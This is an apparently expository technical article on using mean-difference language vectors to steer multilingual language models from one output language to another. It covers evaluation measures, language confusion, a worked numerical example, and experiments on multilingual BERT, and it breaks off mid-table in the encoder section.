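# Adding and subtracting language vectors to switch a model's output language

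## How multilingual models carry language, and how a switch is measured

A multilingual language model, a program that has learned to complete text in many languages, normally answers a Russian question in Russian. A user who wants English adds an instruction. Researchers can also switch the output to English without changing the question, by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a language vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a standard set of test questions for such switches, includes an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, receives a Russian question about how to develop critical thinking. The model answers in Russian even with the instruction "Respond in English". With a Russian-to-English vector and no instruction, it answers in English and still gives advice on critical thinking.

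The instruction's failure has a lot to do with this particular model. Across questions in 32 languages, Llama answered in English 3.7% of the time when instructed to, while Aya-Expanse-8B, which Cohere built for multilingual use, did so 89.1% of the time. The example is therefore good evidence that a vector can switch the output language, but weak evidence about how well prompts work in general.

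### From text to token scores

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then updates these lists. The list that represents a token after a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process as a residual stream: a layer does not replace the hidden state but adds its own output to it. For layer *l*,

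$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)} + \text{FFN}^{(l)}$$

where the attention term brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward term processes the result. In the Llama-type model of *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) there are 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The final hidden state is therefore the sum of the token's starting list and 64 later additions. Steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while its weights stay as they are, puts one more term into that sum.

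After the last layer comes the output matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token *i* is the dot product of the hidden state *h* with that token's vector *e_i*, and a function called softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, write the score as

$$h \cdot e_i = \|h\| \, \|e_i\| \cos(h, e_i)$$

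so a token does well if the hidden state points its way, and also if its own vector happens to be long. The effect of a language vector *v*, multiplied by a steering strength α, is easy to work out at this last step:

$$(h + \alpha v) \cdot e_i = h \cdot e_i + \alpha \, (v \cdot e_i)$$

If *v* points towards the vectors of English tokens and away from those of Russian ones, adding it raises the score of every English token and lowers that of every Russian token, by amounts that do not depend on what the sentence is about. This independence makes the method attractive, but it holds exactly only when *v* is added after the last layer, and only if one ignores the rescaling that most models apply just before the output matrix. A vector added earlier passes through the remaining layers, which are not linear, so its effect on the output can only be found by experiment.

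This literature studies two kinds of model, encoders and decoder-only models. Google's Multilingual BERT is an encoder, trained to restore masked tokens in a sentence using the text on both sides. Llama and the other models behind today's chat assistants are decoder-only, so each position can use only itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token from the last position, adds it to the text, and repeats. An encoder switches language when it fills a masked position with a word from another language, while a decoder-only model has to write a whole answer in that language. Each token a decoder-only model writes becomes input for the next, so an early English word probably helps keep the rest in English, and an early slip into another language can spread in the same way.

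### A language as a direction

All languages go through the same layers and the same 4,096 numbers, so a model can use what it learned from English text in Russian if the two languages produce similar hidden states. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) gives some evidence that this happens. Inputs with the same meaning in different languages had similar hidden states in the intermediate layers, and the researchers could interpret those states through the model's dominant training language by applying the output matrix to them early. The remaining question is how such a model keeps track of the language it is writing.

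One proposal is that a property can correspond to a direction in the space of hidden states. In the classic example, which uses word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "woman" and adding the difference to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The same difference also moves other words from male to female. A language could correspond to a direction too. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) builds a direction between English and Spanish by averaging differences such as "good" minus "bueno" and "bad" minus "malo". If the differences are mostly similar, adding their average moves a vector from Spanish to English without moving it toward "good" or "bad".

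Researchers dispute how far to trust this idea. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that models represent every property as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some properties this way. The strong version is false, because several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because support for one property in one model does not carry over to other properties or models. Word vectors also give reason for caution, since one well-known set solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The survey lists English-to-French translation among the properties that researchers have found as a direction, in the last layer of Llama 2 7B. But the main mathematical results cover only the last layer, and most steering happens in earlier layers.

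In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used word translations in the output matrix to build a direction for each of the 28 pairs among eight Germanic and Romance languages. They compared each word pair with the direction built from the other word pairs. Translations aligned with it, while the average alignment of random word pairs was near zero. Alignment was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

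### What a switch must achieve, and the measures for it

A switch has to put the output in the target language and keep the content that the model would have produced without it. Either can fail alone. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both the language and the content changed. Llama 3.1 was asked in German which star is closest to Earth, with a request to answer in French. It replied in German that the star is Proxima Centauri. With a language vector added, it replied in clumsy French that the star is the Sun, which is correct. A classifier that only detects French would not detect this change in content.

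The simplest measure of output language is the forcing rate, the share of outputs that a language classifier assigns to the target language. *CLaS-Bench* uses fastText, a small program that predicts the language of a text, to classify 2,240 outputs per target language, from 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Seventy of those questions are already in the target language, so a model that always answered in the language of the question would score about 3.1%. Llama's 3.7% for English is barely higher. Because the classifier gives each output only one label, an answer that slips back into Russian near its end can still count as English.

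Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, use a stricter measure, the line-level pass rate. They split each answer into lines, run fastText on every line of more than four words, and report the share of answers in which all those lines are in the right language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) keeps this definition, but Sterz and colleagues describe the measure as the percentage of lines in the right language. The two definitions can give very different results. If ten answers have ten lines each, and one line in every answer is in the wrong language, 90% of the lines are right but no answer passes. Under Marchisio and colleagues' definition, the 88.0% they report for OpenAI's GPT-4o on Portuguese answers to English prompts means that about one answer in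 eight had at least one line in the wrong language.

The word-level pass rate has the same problem. Marchisio and colleagues compute it over answers, excluding those that already failed the line-level check, whereas *TLPO* (2026), which presents a training method to reduce stray words, computes it over words. Comparing figures between papers therefore requires checking each paper's formula.

Recent work usually measures content by relevance, scored by a second language model acting as a judge. In *CLaS-Bench* the judge, Qwen-3-8B, gives 0 to an answer that is unrelated or gibberish, 1 to one that is partly relevant or incomplete, and 2 to one that is clearly relevant and coherent; the score is the average divided by two. The judge is instructed to ignore the answer's language, which keeps relevance separate from the measure of output language, so an answer in the wrong language can get full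 marks. Llama's replies to the English instruction scored 92.6% for relevance, although nearly all of them were in some other language.

Comparing sentence embeddings is an easier way to check content because it needs no judge. A multilingual embedding model turns sentences into vectors so that translations land close together, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the sentences are. This method does need a reference text, and it is coarse. For example, a sentence and its negation can come out very similar because they share most of their words.

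Task accuracy measures whether the model still answers correctly, but it is also scored in different ways. Sterz and colleagues, using the MultiQ question set, count an answer as correct only if it is also in the expected language. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, score mathematical problems for correctness and record the language separately. In one of their runs, with a small DeepSeek model on Bengali problems, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9% between the easiest level and the next, while the share of answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%. Under the MultiQ rule, the model could have scored at most 0.5% on the harder level.

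Papers often combine forcing and relevance into their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

which stays low if either part is low. Take a method with a forcing rate *F* of 0.95 and a relevance *R* of 0.60. The product is 0.57, twice that is 1.14, and division by 1.55 gives 0.74. A method with 0.60 and 0.95 also gets 0.74. The first nearly always reaches the target language and often damages the answer, and the second leaves the answer intact but misses the language four times in ten. A user would want to know which one they have.

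In *CLaS-Bench*, two methods of steering Llama got nearly the same score for different reasons. One scored 28.6 steering it into Czech, with a forcing rate of 17.3% and relevance of 82.7%, so most answers were sensible but in the wrong language. The other scored 28.7 steering it into Kazakh, with a forcing rate of 71.4% and relevance of 17.9%, so the model mostly wrote text that the classifier identified as Kazakh, but little of it was useful.

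The combined score also does not show whether the same answers succeed on both measures, because each measure is an average over all outputs. Suppose a method leaves half of the answers untouched in the source language and turns the other half into gibberish in the target language, though I know of no method that behaves quite like this. Forcing and relevance are both 0.50, and so is their harmonic mean, although not one answer is a successful switch.

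### Language confusion

The practical reason for this work is language confusion, in which a model answers in a language other than the one the user wrote in or asked for. Marchisio and colleagues introduced the term, and they distinguish whole answers in the wrong language from stray lines and words. They test cases where the user writes in a language and expects a reply in it, and cases where the user writes in English but asks for an answer in another language. They don't count ordinary mixing, such as an English technical term in a Japanese sentence, as confusion, though automatic detectors sometimes do.

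In 2024, Llama 3 70B, an English-centred model, had a line-level pass rate of only 46.0% when users wrote in their own language. Its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 99.0% within months, but the remaining errors were harder to see. Sterz and colleagues found that the 8B version of Llama 3.1 passed 91.0% of the time when an English prompt asked for another language and 33.1% when the prompt was not in English. The two figures come from different benchmarks, so the exact gap means little, but it is too wide to be explained by the different questions alone. Commercial models still made occasional errors in autumn 2025. On a test in languages with non-Latin scripts, Zhang and colleagues found stray Latin letters in 0.67% of answers from GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

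The problem of models answering in the wrong language has partly returned with models that reason at length before answering. Shafique and Marchisio told such models to think and answer in the user's language. On Chinese mathematics problems, the share of answers in Chinese from OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 77.6% at the easiest level to 13.9% at the next level. A larger Qwen model kept its answers, though not its reasoning, in the right language at every level, and the problem seems to be worst in small open models.

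There is some reason to think a modest push toward the right language could help. Zhang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B was about to mix languages, its top three candidate tokens included one in the right language 99.29% of the time. They used this to block the wrong tokens rather than to steer the model, but it suggests that the right words are available and the model scores them slightly too low. Retraining on multilingual examples also reduces language confusion, but it requires collecting those examples. A language vector needs only ordinary text in each language and doesn't change the model's weights.

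A vector that changed only the language would be evidence that a model keeps language and content in separable parts of its hidden states. So far, Marinov and colleagues find that even the languages are "largely separable but not independent" of one another.

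## Computing a language vector from average activations

To compute a vector that switches a model from English to French, a researcher first runs English text through the model and records the hidden state of every token at one chosen layer. The model doesn't need to generate any text. In a Llama-type model, a 20-token sentence gives 20 lists of 4,096 numbers. Averaging the lists from all the sentences, entry by entry, gives one list of 4,096 numbers, the English language mean at that layer. The researcher computes a French language mean from French text in the same way. Subtracting the English mean from the French mean gives the mean difference, the simplest language vector for this switch.

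Let $h_i$ be the hidden state of token *i* at the chosen layer, and $n_L$ the number of tokens of text in language *L*. For a source language *S* and a target language *T*,

$$m_L = \frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n_L} h_i, \qquad v = m_T - m_S, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h'$ is the hidden state after steering with strength α. Each layer has its own means, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 different vectors for the same pair of languages. The computation is cheap. Ten million tokens produce about 41 billion numbers per layer, but a program only has to keep a running total and a count.

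Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) gave these formulas for multilingual BERT in *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization*. *CLaS-Bench* applies the same subtraction to Llama-3.1, then divides the difference by its length so that α alone sets the size of the shift. Sterz and colleagues also divide by the length. The same α can therefore produce shifts of different sizes in different papers.

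### Why subtraction should leave the language

The argument for averaging starts by writing a hidden state as a sum of four parts:

$$h_i = g + \lambda_L + c_i + \varepsilon_i$$

All hidden states at that layer share the common part *g*. The language part $\lambda_L$ is the same for every token of language *L*. The content part $c_i$ depends on what the token means in its context, and the remainder $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else.

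*It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) split the hidden states of multilingual BERT into a language part and a word-meaning part at right angles to each other. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) treated the state for "capital of Canada" as an Ottawa part plus an English part, and the state for its Dutch translation as the same Ottawa part plus a Dutch part. If that is right, a blend of 30% of the Dutch state and 70% of the English one still contains the whole Ottawa part. When the researchers fed such blends to the later layers, accuracy on the facts was generally between the accuracies for the two languages.

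Averaging the sum over all the tokens of a language gives

$$m_L = g + \lambda_L + \bar{c}_L + \bar{\varepsilon}_L$$

and subtracting one language from the other gives

$$m_T - m_S = (\lambda_T - \lambda_S) + (\bar{c}_T - \bar{c}_S) + (\bar{\varepsilon}_T - \bar{\varepsilon}_S)$$

Subtracting the averages always removes the common part. It also removes the content part if the two sets of text have the same mix of content, so that their average content parts are equal. If the remainder varies randomly around zero in both languages, its average shrinks as the amount of text grows. If all this holds, only the difference between the two language parts is left.

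Switching between English and French can work even if the English mean contains a lot of information about topics such as politics and football, as long as the French mean contains the same amount of each. Liu and colleagues made the stronger assumption that the language mean contains no semantic information, which they admitted "seems naive".

The split between *g* and the language parts is also ambiguous, because adding any fixed vector to *g* and subtracting it from every language part leaves all the hidden states unchanged. So no measurement can isolate the French part, and only differences between languages are well defined. This doesn't affect switching from English to French, but it matters when there is no source language to subtract.

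### A worked example

Consider a toy model with three numbers in each hidden state and three words in its vocabulary. The English mean is (2, 1, 0) and the French mean is (0, 1, 2), so

$$v = (0,1,2) - (2,1,0) = (-2, 0, 2)$$

The model is about to name an animal, and its final hidden state is *h* = (2.2, 3, 0.1). The output vectors are (1, 1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1, 1) for "chien" (French for dog) and (0, −1, 1) for "chat" (French for cat). Their dot products with *h* give starting scores of 2.2 + 3 = 5.2 for "dog" and 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 for "chien". Adding the language vector after the last layer changes the scores as follows.

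| Strength α | Hidden state | dog | chien | chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.2, 3, 0.1) | 5.2 | 3.1 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | (1.2, 3, 1.1) | 4.2 | 4.1 | −1.9 |
| 1 | (0.2, 3, 2.1) | 3.2 | 5.1 | −0.9 |

At strength 0.5 "dog" still wins, though only just: softmax gives it 52% and "chien" 47%. At strength 1 "chien" wins with 87%. Each unit of strength takes 2 from the score of "dog" and adds 2 to that of "chien", so the scores are equal when

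$$5.2 - 2\alpha = 3.1 + 2\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2.1}{4} = 0.525$$

"Chat" gains as much as "chien", so it stays 6 points behind at every strength. The vector determines the language, and the second number in the hidden state determines the animal. That number stays at 3 because both means have a 1 in that position, so their difference is 0 there. This is a small example of how subtracting the means cancels content.

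If the researcher first scaled *v* to length 1, as *CLaS-Bench* does, the crossover would come at about 1.48 instead of 0.525. The original *v* has length √8, or about 2.83, so the scaled vector needs a coefficient 2.83 times as large to produce the same shift.

### Steering towards one language

When a user writes in Hindi and gets an answer with English words in it, the goal is to make the model write more consistently in Hindi. Since the user doesn't want to switch languages, there is no obvious source mean to subtract. Adding the Hindi mean alone would also add the common part *g* and the average content of the text used to compute the mean, which would push the hidden state in directions unrelated to Hindi.

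Sterz and colleagues, whose method is called ReCoVeR, handle this by subtracting the average of all the language means. For a set of *K* languages,

$$\bar{m} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{L} m_L, \qquad r_L = m_L - \bar{m}$$

They call $\bar{m}$ the content vector, though by the sum above it also contains the common part and the average of the language parts. The vector $r_L$ is the difference between language $L$ and the average language. To strengthen Hindi, they add $r_{\text{Hindi}}$, scaled to a chosen length.

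For a switch between two languages they use $r_T - r_S$, and here the extra subtraction makes no difference:

$$r_T - r_S = (m_T - \bar{m}) - (m_S - \bar{m}) = m_T - m_S$$

So in a switch from English to French, the ReCoVeR vector is the plain mean difference. Adding a third language with mean (1, 4, 1) to the toy model shows this. The average of the three means is (1, 2, 1), so the French vector becomes (−1, −1, 1) and the English vector (1, −1, −1). French minus English is (−2, 0, 2), as before. The French vector alone, however, has −1 in the place that separates dogs from cats, because the third language's mean is unusually high there. The choice of the other languages in the set therefore affects the result when a researcher steers towards one language, but not in a switch between two.

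Sterz and colleagues claim as an advantage of their method that adding a new language doesn't require recomputing the existing vectors. This is exactly true for switches, because $\bar{m}$ cancels out. For steering towards a single language, a new language would change $\bar{m}$ and therefore every $r_L$, unless the researcher keeps the old average. The change is small when there are many languages. Sterz and colleagues also train a version that multiplies the source vector by a number β before subtracting it. If β is not 1, a 1 − β share of $\bar{m}$ remains in the result, so the average matters again.

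Other researchers subtract the mean of all the *other* languages from the target mean:

$$w_T = m_T - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{L \neq T} m_L$$

This looks like a third method, but a line of algebra shows that

$$r_T = \frac{K-1}{K}\, w_T$$

when every language counts equally. The two vectors point in the same direction and differ slightly in length, by a factor of 31/32 in a set of 32 languages, and scaling to a fixed length removes even that. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry to a competition on cultural knowledge, uses this form with about 1,000 sentences per language. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) uses it too, but computes the means on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list with few non-zero entries. It also pools the tokens of all the other languages, so a language with more tokens in the pool weighs more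 and the equality is only approximate.

Researchers can also get a language direction by training a classifier or by using other statistical methods, such as principal component analysis, which require more than computing averages.

### Parallel text, and what leaks in without it

A parallel corpus is the surest way to get the same mix of content in both languages. Sterz and colleagues use FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with translations in 200 languages, on the hypothesis that differences between the hidden states of two translations come mainly from the language. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, subtract each English text's average from that of its translation and then average the differences. This gives the same vector as averaging each language separately and then subtracting, because an average of differences equals the difference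 of the averages. Parallel text therefore helps only by matching the content across languages.

*CLaS-Bench* uses unmatched text from CulturaX, a large collection of web pages, and its vectors still switch Llama reliably into most of the 32 languages. However, web pages in different languages cover different subjects, and the vector includes that difference. A small difference in subject does little harm at low strength but more as the strength increases. Suppose the French text in the toy example had more about dogs, which raised the middle number of the French mean from 1 to 1.5. The vector would then be (−2, 0.5, 2), and each unit of strength would add 2.5 to "chien" but only 1.5 to "chat". If the hidden state were about a cat, say (2.2, −3, 0.1), "chat" would start 6 points ahead of "chien", and its lead would shrink by 1 point per unit of strength. Beyond strength 6, the model would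 write about a dog instead of a cat.

Parallel text doesn't remove every difference. Translations often read differently from text written by native speakers, and their style affects the mean. More important, the vector depends on the kind of text used, which it would hardly do if the four-part sum held exactly with a purely random remainder. Kirtane and Huang tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions in many languages, with solved examples in English in the prompt, and added a language vector to the prompt's hidden states. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 61.4% without a vector, 64.3% with vectors from text of the same task, and 58.9% with vectors from the general parallel sentences of FLORES. On the mathematics problems of MGSM, the figures were 61.0%, 65.9% and 62.0%.

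This experiment measures correct answers rather than output language, so it doesn't show that FLORES vectors are bad at switching languages. It does suggest that a vector computed from one kind of text doesn't isolate language. The task vectors don't either. For tasks with worked reasoning, Kirtane and Huang put the same English reasoning into both the English and the target-language text, so their French vector compares English and French questions that both come with English reasoning.

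Tokenisation can also add differences other than language to the vector. A model may represent a word in a well-covered language as one token but split a word in a less common language into five. Most of the tokens averaged for the less common language are then fragments, so the vector includes the difference between whole words and fragments as well as the difference between languages. Shared tokens, such as numbers, names and punctuation, shorten the vector instead. If a fifth of the tokens are the same in both texts and have roughly the same hidden states, the mean difference keeps its direction but loses a fifth of its length. The overlap can be large. In Liu and colleagues' data for multilingual BERT, 3,911 of the 8,552 different tokens in the French text also occurred in the English text.

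### Which tokens to average, and how much text

Most of these methods average over all tokens. The alternative is to take only the last token of each text, the only one that can use the whole text in a decoder-only model. Kirtane and Huang compared the two on MGSM. Vectors from all tokens gave 65.9% accuracy and vectors from the last token gave 59.9%, slightly below the 61.0% that the model got with no vector. All-token vectors did better in eleven of the twelve languages and tied in Japanese. The last token is often a full stop, which probably carries little information about the language. Kirtane and Huang explain the gap similarly.

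Many models put a marker at the start of every text. Sterz and colleagues leave it out of the average because they assume that it encodes the language less. There is a stronger reason to leave it out in decoder-only models, where the marker can attend only to itself and so has the same hidden state in every text. This hidden state doesn't fully cancel in the subtraction when the texts in the two languages have different numbers of tokens. If an English sentence has 10 tokens and its Thai translation has 20, the marker makes up a tenth of one average and a twentieth of the other, so a twentieth of its hidden state ends up in the vector. *Multilingual Steering by Design* leaves out all special tokens.

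Papers also differ in how they weight long texts. Liu and colleagues average over all the tokens in the corpus, while Sterz and colleagues average within each sentence first and then over sentences. If one sentence has 5 tokens and another has 45, the longer one gets 90% of the weight in the first method and 50% in the second. The difference probably matters little when sentences have similar lengths, as in FLORES.

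The amount of text used varies widely. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) uses 50 sentences per language, Liu and colleagues used about 5 million tokens of Wikipedia, and *CLaS-Bench* uses 10 million tokens. A small sample can work because the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of tokens. If 50 sentences contain 1,250 tokens, and the tokens were independent, the error in each entry would be under 3% of the standard deviation across tokens. Tokens in one sentence are not independent, so the real error is larger, but adding text soon brings little improvement. More text also doesn't correct for a difference in topics, which affects the average however many tokens are used. For switching language, a few hundred parallel sentences are therefore a reasonable choice where they exist, with web text for languages that lack them.

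*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* overwrites only the hidden-state entries with the largest differences between two means, instead of adding a full vector. With parallel text, it compares the means for the target language and English at the last layer. With only target-language text, it compares the mean at the last layer with the mean at a middle layer, where hidden states in models like Llama 2 resemble English ones whatever the input. In Llama 2 7B, the two methods' selections overlapped by 77.6% for the top 50 entries and 44.6% for the top 400. Two random selections of 400 from the 4,096 entries would overlap by about 10%, so the methods find mostly the same strongest entries but differ more on weaker ones. The paper also reports better results with parallel text.

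Errors in the means also do more damage in some uses than in others. Liu and colleagues tried to match sentences with their translations by comparing average hidden states, either after subtracting each language's own mean or after shifting one language by the difference between the means. On the German-English test set, subtracting each language's mean lowered the score from 63.2 to 59.6, while shifting one language raised it to 65.8. They explain that subtracting a whole mean leaves a short vector, and an error of a given size changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

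### Related languages have similar vectors

Language vectors computed this way reflect the relations between languages. In *CLaS-Bench*, the vectors have high cosine similarity within the Romance, Germanic and Slavic groups. Kirtane and Huang computed English-to-target vectors for 19 languages from the same FLORES sentences at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. Hindi and Urdu were closest at 0.024, followed by Catalan and Galician at 0.027. Random vectors were all about 1 apart.

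The comparison with random vectors overstates how similar the languages are. Every language vector has the same English mean subtracted from it, which makes any two of them more alike. If English and two other languages had mean vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, the two language vectors would be at a cosine distance of 0.5 instead of 1, and closer still if the English mean were longer. The order of the distances is therefore better evidence than their size. Two results don't depend on subtracting English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* compares each language with all the others and finds the same family groups in Google's Gemma-2-9B, along with some similarity across all families. When *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* compared layers instead of languages, French shared 152 of its top 400 entries with Spanish and 143 with German, but only 88 with Japanese, where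 about 39 would be expected by chance.

The similarity has practical effects. On MGSM, Kirtane and Huang replaced each language's vector with another language's, scaled to the same length. Average accuracy was 65.9% with a language's own vector, 63.6% with its nearest neighbour's, 62.1% with the most distant language's and 62.4% with a random vector. These differences amount to a few questions per language, and accuracy in German was slightly higher with the French vector than with the German one.

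Language family explains only part of the similarity. Japanese and Chinese were fairly close in Kirtane and Huang's analysis, at 0.146, though they are unrelated languages that share many characters. Basque and Turkish are also unrelated, but both use the Latin alphabet and build long words from many endings. Hindi and Urdu are the closest pair of all, even though Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic one, so vectors can be similar without a shared script. Bulgarian and Greek, at 0.041, use different scripts and are not closely related, but they are neighbours in the Balkans.

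*The Latin Substrate* (2026) separated script from language by changing the script and keeping the language the same. It used Hindi and Arabic, which people write both in their own scripts and in Latin letters. It built a vector from native to Latin script for each language and averaged the two. The average also worked on languages with other scripts. The reverse vector did not move Latin-script languages into any single script, which makes sense, since "not Latin" covers many scripts. The evidence comes from only two languages, but it means that an ordinary English-to-Hindi mean difference probably contains a change of script as well as language, while an English-to-French one contains almost no change of script.

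## Changing the predicted language in multilingual encoders

Researchers first tried language vectors on two encoders, Google's multilingual BERT and Facebook's XLM-R. Both learned to predict masked tokens, which make up 15% of each text according to *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026). Multilingual BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, without paired translations or markers for a text's language. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups studied how the model's hidden states for a sentence relate to those for its translation.

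### Finding a translation by shifting a sentence

In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) ran 5,000 English sentences and their German translations through the model separately. At each layer they averaged the hidden states of a sentence's tokens, leaving out the special markers at the start and end, to get one vector per sentence. They then computed the mean difference between the German and English vectors and added it to every English vector. If the two languages' vectors differ only by a constant, each shifted vector should match the vector of its German translation. They counted how often the nearest German vector was the correct translation's.

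Accuracy was over 50% at all layers except the bottom ones, and it fell in the last few. A random guess among 5,000 sentences would be right 0.02% of the time. The curves for English to Russian and between Hindi and Urdu were similar. Pires and colleagues suggest that the lower layers hold more information about individual tokens, which differ between languages, and that the last layers need language-specific information to predict the missing word. They computed the mean difference from the same sentences they tested it on, but each pair contributes only 1/5,000 of it, so this overlap can't explain the result.

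Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, stated the assumption behind the shift, which is that a sentence vector is the sum of a language part and a content part. They estimated each language's part by averaging the vectors of many Wikipedia sentences, then subtracted it from every sentence vector in that language, which moves the language's average to zero. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, added XLM-R and other models. They searched for translations among 3,000 sentences in six languages and averaged the results over all 30 directions.

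| Treatment of the sentence vectors | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Subtract each language's mean | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Multiply by a trained matrix | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Most translations were already the nearest sentence before any correction. Subtracting the means removed 28% of the remaining errors in multilingual BERT and 34% in XLM-R. Libovický and colleagues trained the matrix on 500 to 3,000 sentence pairs per language. It can rotate and stretch the vectors as well as move them, and it removed over 90% of the errors. Judging by this test, a constant vector accounts for only part of the difference between two languages in these models, while a linear map accounts for nearly all of it. The eighth of the twelve layers gave the best results in both models.

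The test is fairly easy, because the right sentence only has to be closer than 2,999 others that mostly concern different things. Libovický and colleagues point out that spotting keywords could be enough. They also tried a harder task, predicting how many corrections a machine translation needs from its distance to the source sentence. For multilingual BERT, the correlation was 0.005 after subtracting the means and 0.163 with the trained matrix, compared with 0.419 for a predictor trained on the task itself. The vectors match sentences by rough content but don't capture the small differences in meaning that make a translation good or bad.

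Both studies also trained a classifier to identify a sentence's language from its vector. Subtracting the language means lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 28.5% in the 2019 study, but only from 96.0% to 85.3% in the 2020 study. The 85.3% is odd because a linear classifier should learn nothing from languages that all have the same average. With static word vectors, which have one fixed vector per word, accuracy did fall to chance, from 99.5% to 2.3% for 44 languages. The subtracted means probably did not exactly match the averages of the classifier's own data. I would not read much into either figure for multilingual BERT, and the retrieval results are a better guide to what subtraction does.

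### Adding the vector inside multilingual BERT

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, changed the model's predictions, whereas the experiments above only compared vectors it had already produced. They gave the model an English sentence with no tokens masked, added the mean difference to every token's hidden state at one layer, and ran the remaining layers. They then took the model's most probable token at each position. Normally, multilingual BERT predicts tokens in the language of its input. When a word is missing from an English sentence, for example, the model is very unlikely to fill the gap with a Chinese token.

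Liu and colleagues used two measures. The conversion rate is the share of output tokens that belong to the target language. If $V_s$ and $V_t$ are the sets of tokens that occur in source-language and target-language text, and *y* stands for the output tokens, then

$$\text{conversion rate} = \frac{\#\{y \in V_t - V_s\}}{\#\{y\} - \#\{y \in V_s \cap V_t\}}$$

The conversion rate excludes tokens that occur in both languages, such as commas and numbers, from both the numerator and the denominator. If an output has 20 tokens, of which 5 occur in both languages, 9 only in Chinese and 6 only in English, the conversion rate is 9/15, or 60%. Of the 3,866 tokens in the Chinese set, 1,325 also occur in the English set.

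BLEU-1 measures whether the converted tokens are the right ones. It is the percentage of output tokens that also occur, in any order, in a human translation of the sentence. A token counts at most as many times as it appears in the human translation. Suppose the model's whole output is the Chinese particle 的, which means roughly "of", repeated ten times, and the human translation contains it once. The conversion rate is then 100%, but BLEU-1 is 10.

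The sentences came from XNLI, which has human translations of the same test sentences in 15 languages. The table gives the conversion rate at layer 10 for three steering strengths, and the best BLEU-1 over all layers and strengths.

| Direction | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Best BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 47.8% | 90.0% | 99.5% | 23.21 (layer 7, strength 2) |
| English to Greek | 62.1% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 19.13 (layer 10, strength 3) |
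| English to French | 41.7% | 75.7% | 96.3% | 12.18 (layer 11, strength 3) |
| English to Swahili | 15.3% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 9.11 (layer 11, strength 3) |
| French to English | 49.6% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 12.27 (layer 10, strength 3) |
| Chinese to English | 23.9% | 60.8% | 91.4% | 8.58 (layer 11, strength 3) |

The vector clearly controls the predicted language. Liu and colleagues also report that the model never produced tokens from a third language as they increased the vector's strength, and that it always stayed in the source language when the strength was negative. A random vector of the same size would be unlikely to have these effects.

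At strength 1, however, more than half of the countable tokens stayed English in the Chinese experiment. This strength moves the average English hidden state exactly onto the Chinese mean, so it should be enough if a hidden state were simply a language part plus a content part. One likely reason it isn't enough is that no input tokens were masked, so by layer 10 the hidden state of "girl" already contains a lot of information about that English token, and the model can predict it by copying.

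The BLEU-1 scores are low: even in the best case, fewer than a quarter of the output tokens matched the human translation, and some of the matches were probably full stops and commas. The two measures differ most clearly for Swahili, where conversion was complete but the BLEU-1 score was 9.11. The best scores are also somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of 36 combinations of layer and strength on the same sentences that they scored.

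### Why strong shifts produce commas

Liu and colleagues print the outputs for the sentence "The girl that can help me is all the way across town." The French versions begin as follows.

| Strength | Beginning of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | girl qui can help me est all la way across town |
| 2 | girl qui de help me est all la way dans |
| 3 | , de , me , all la |

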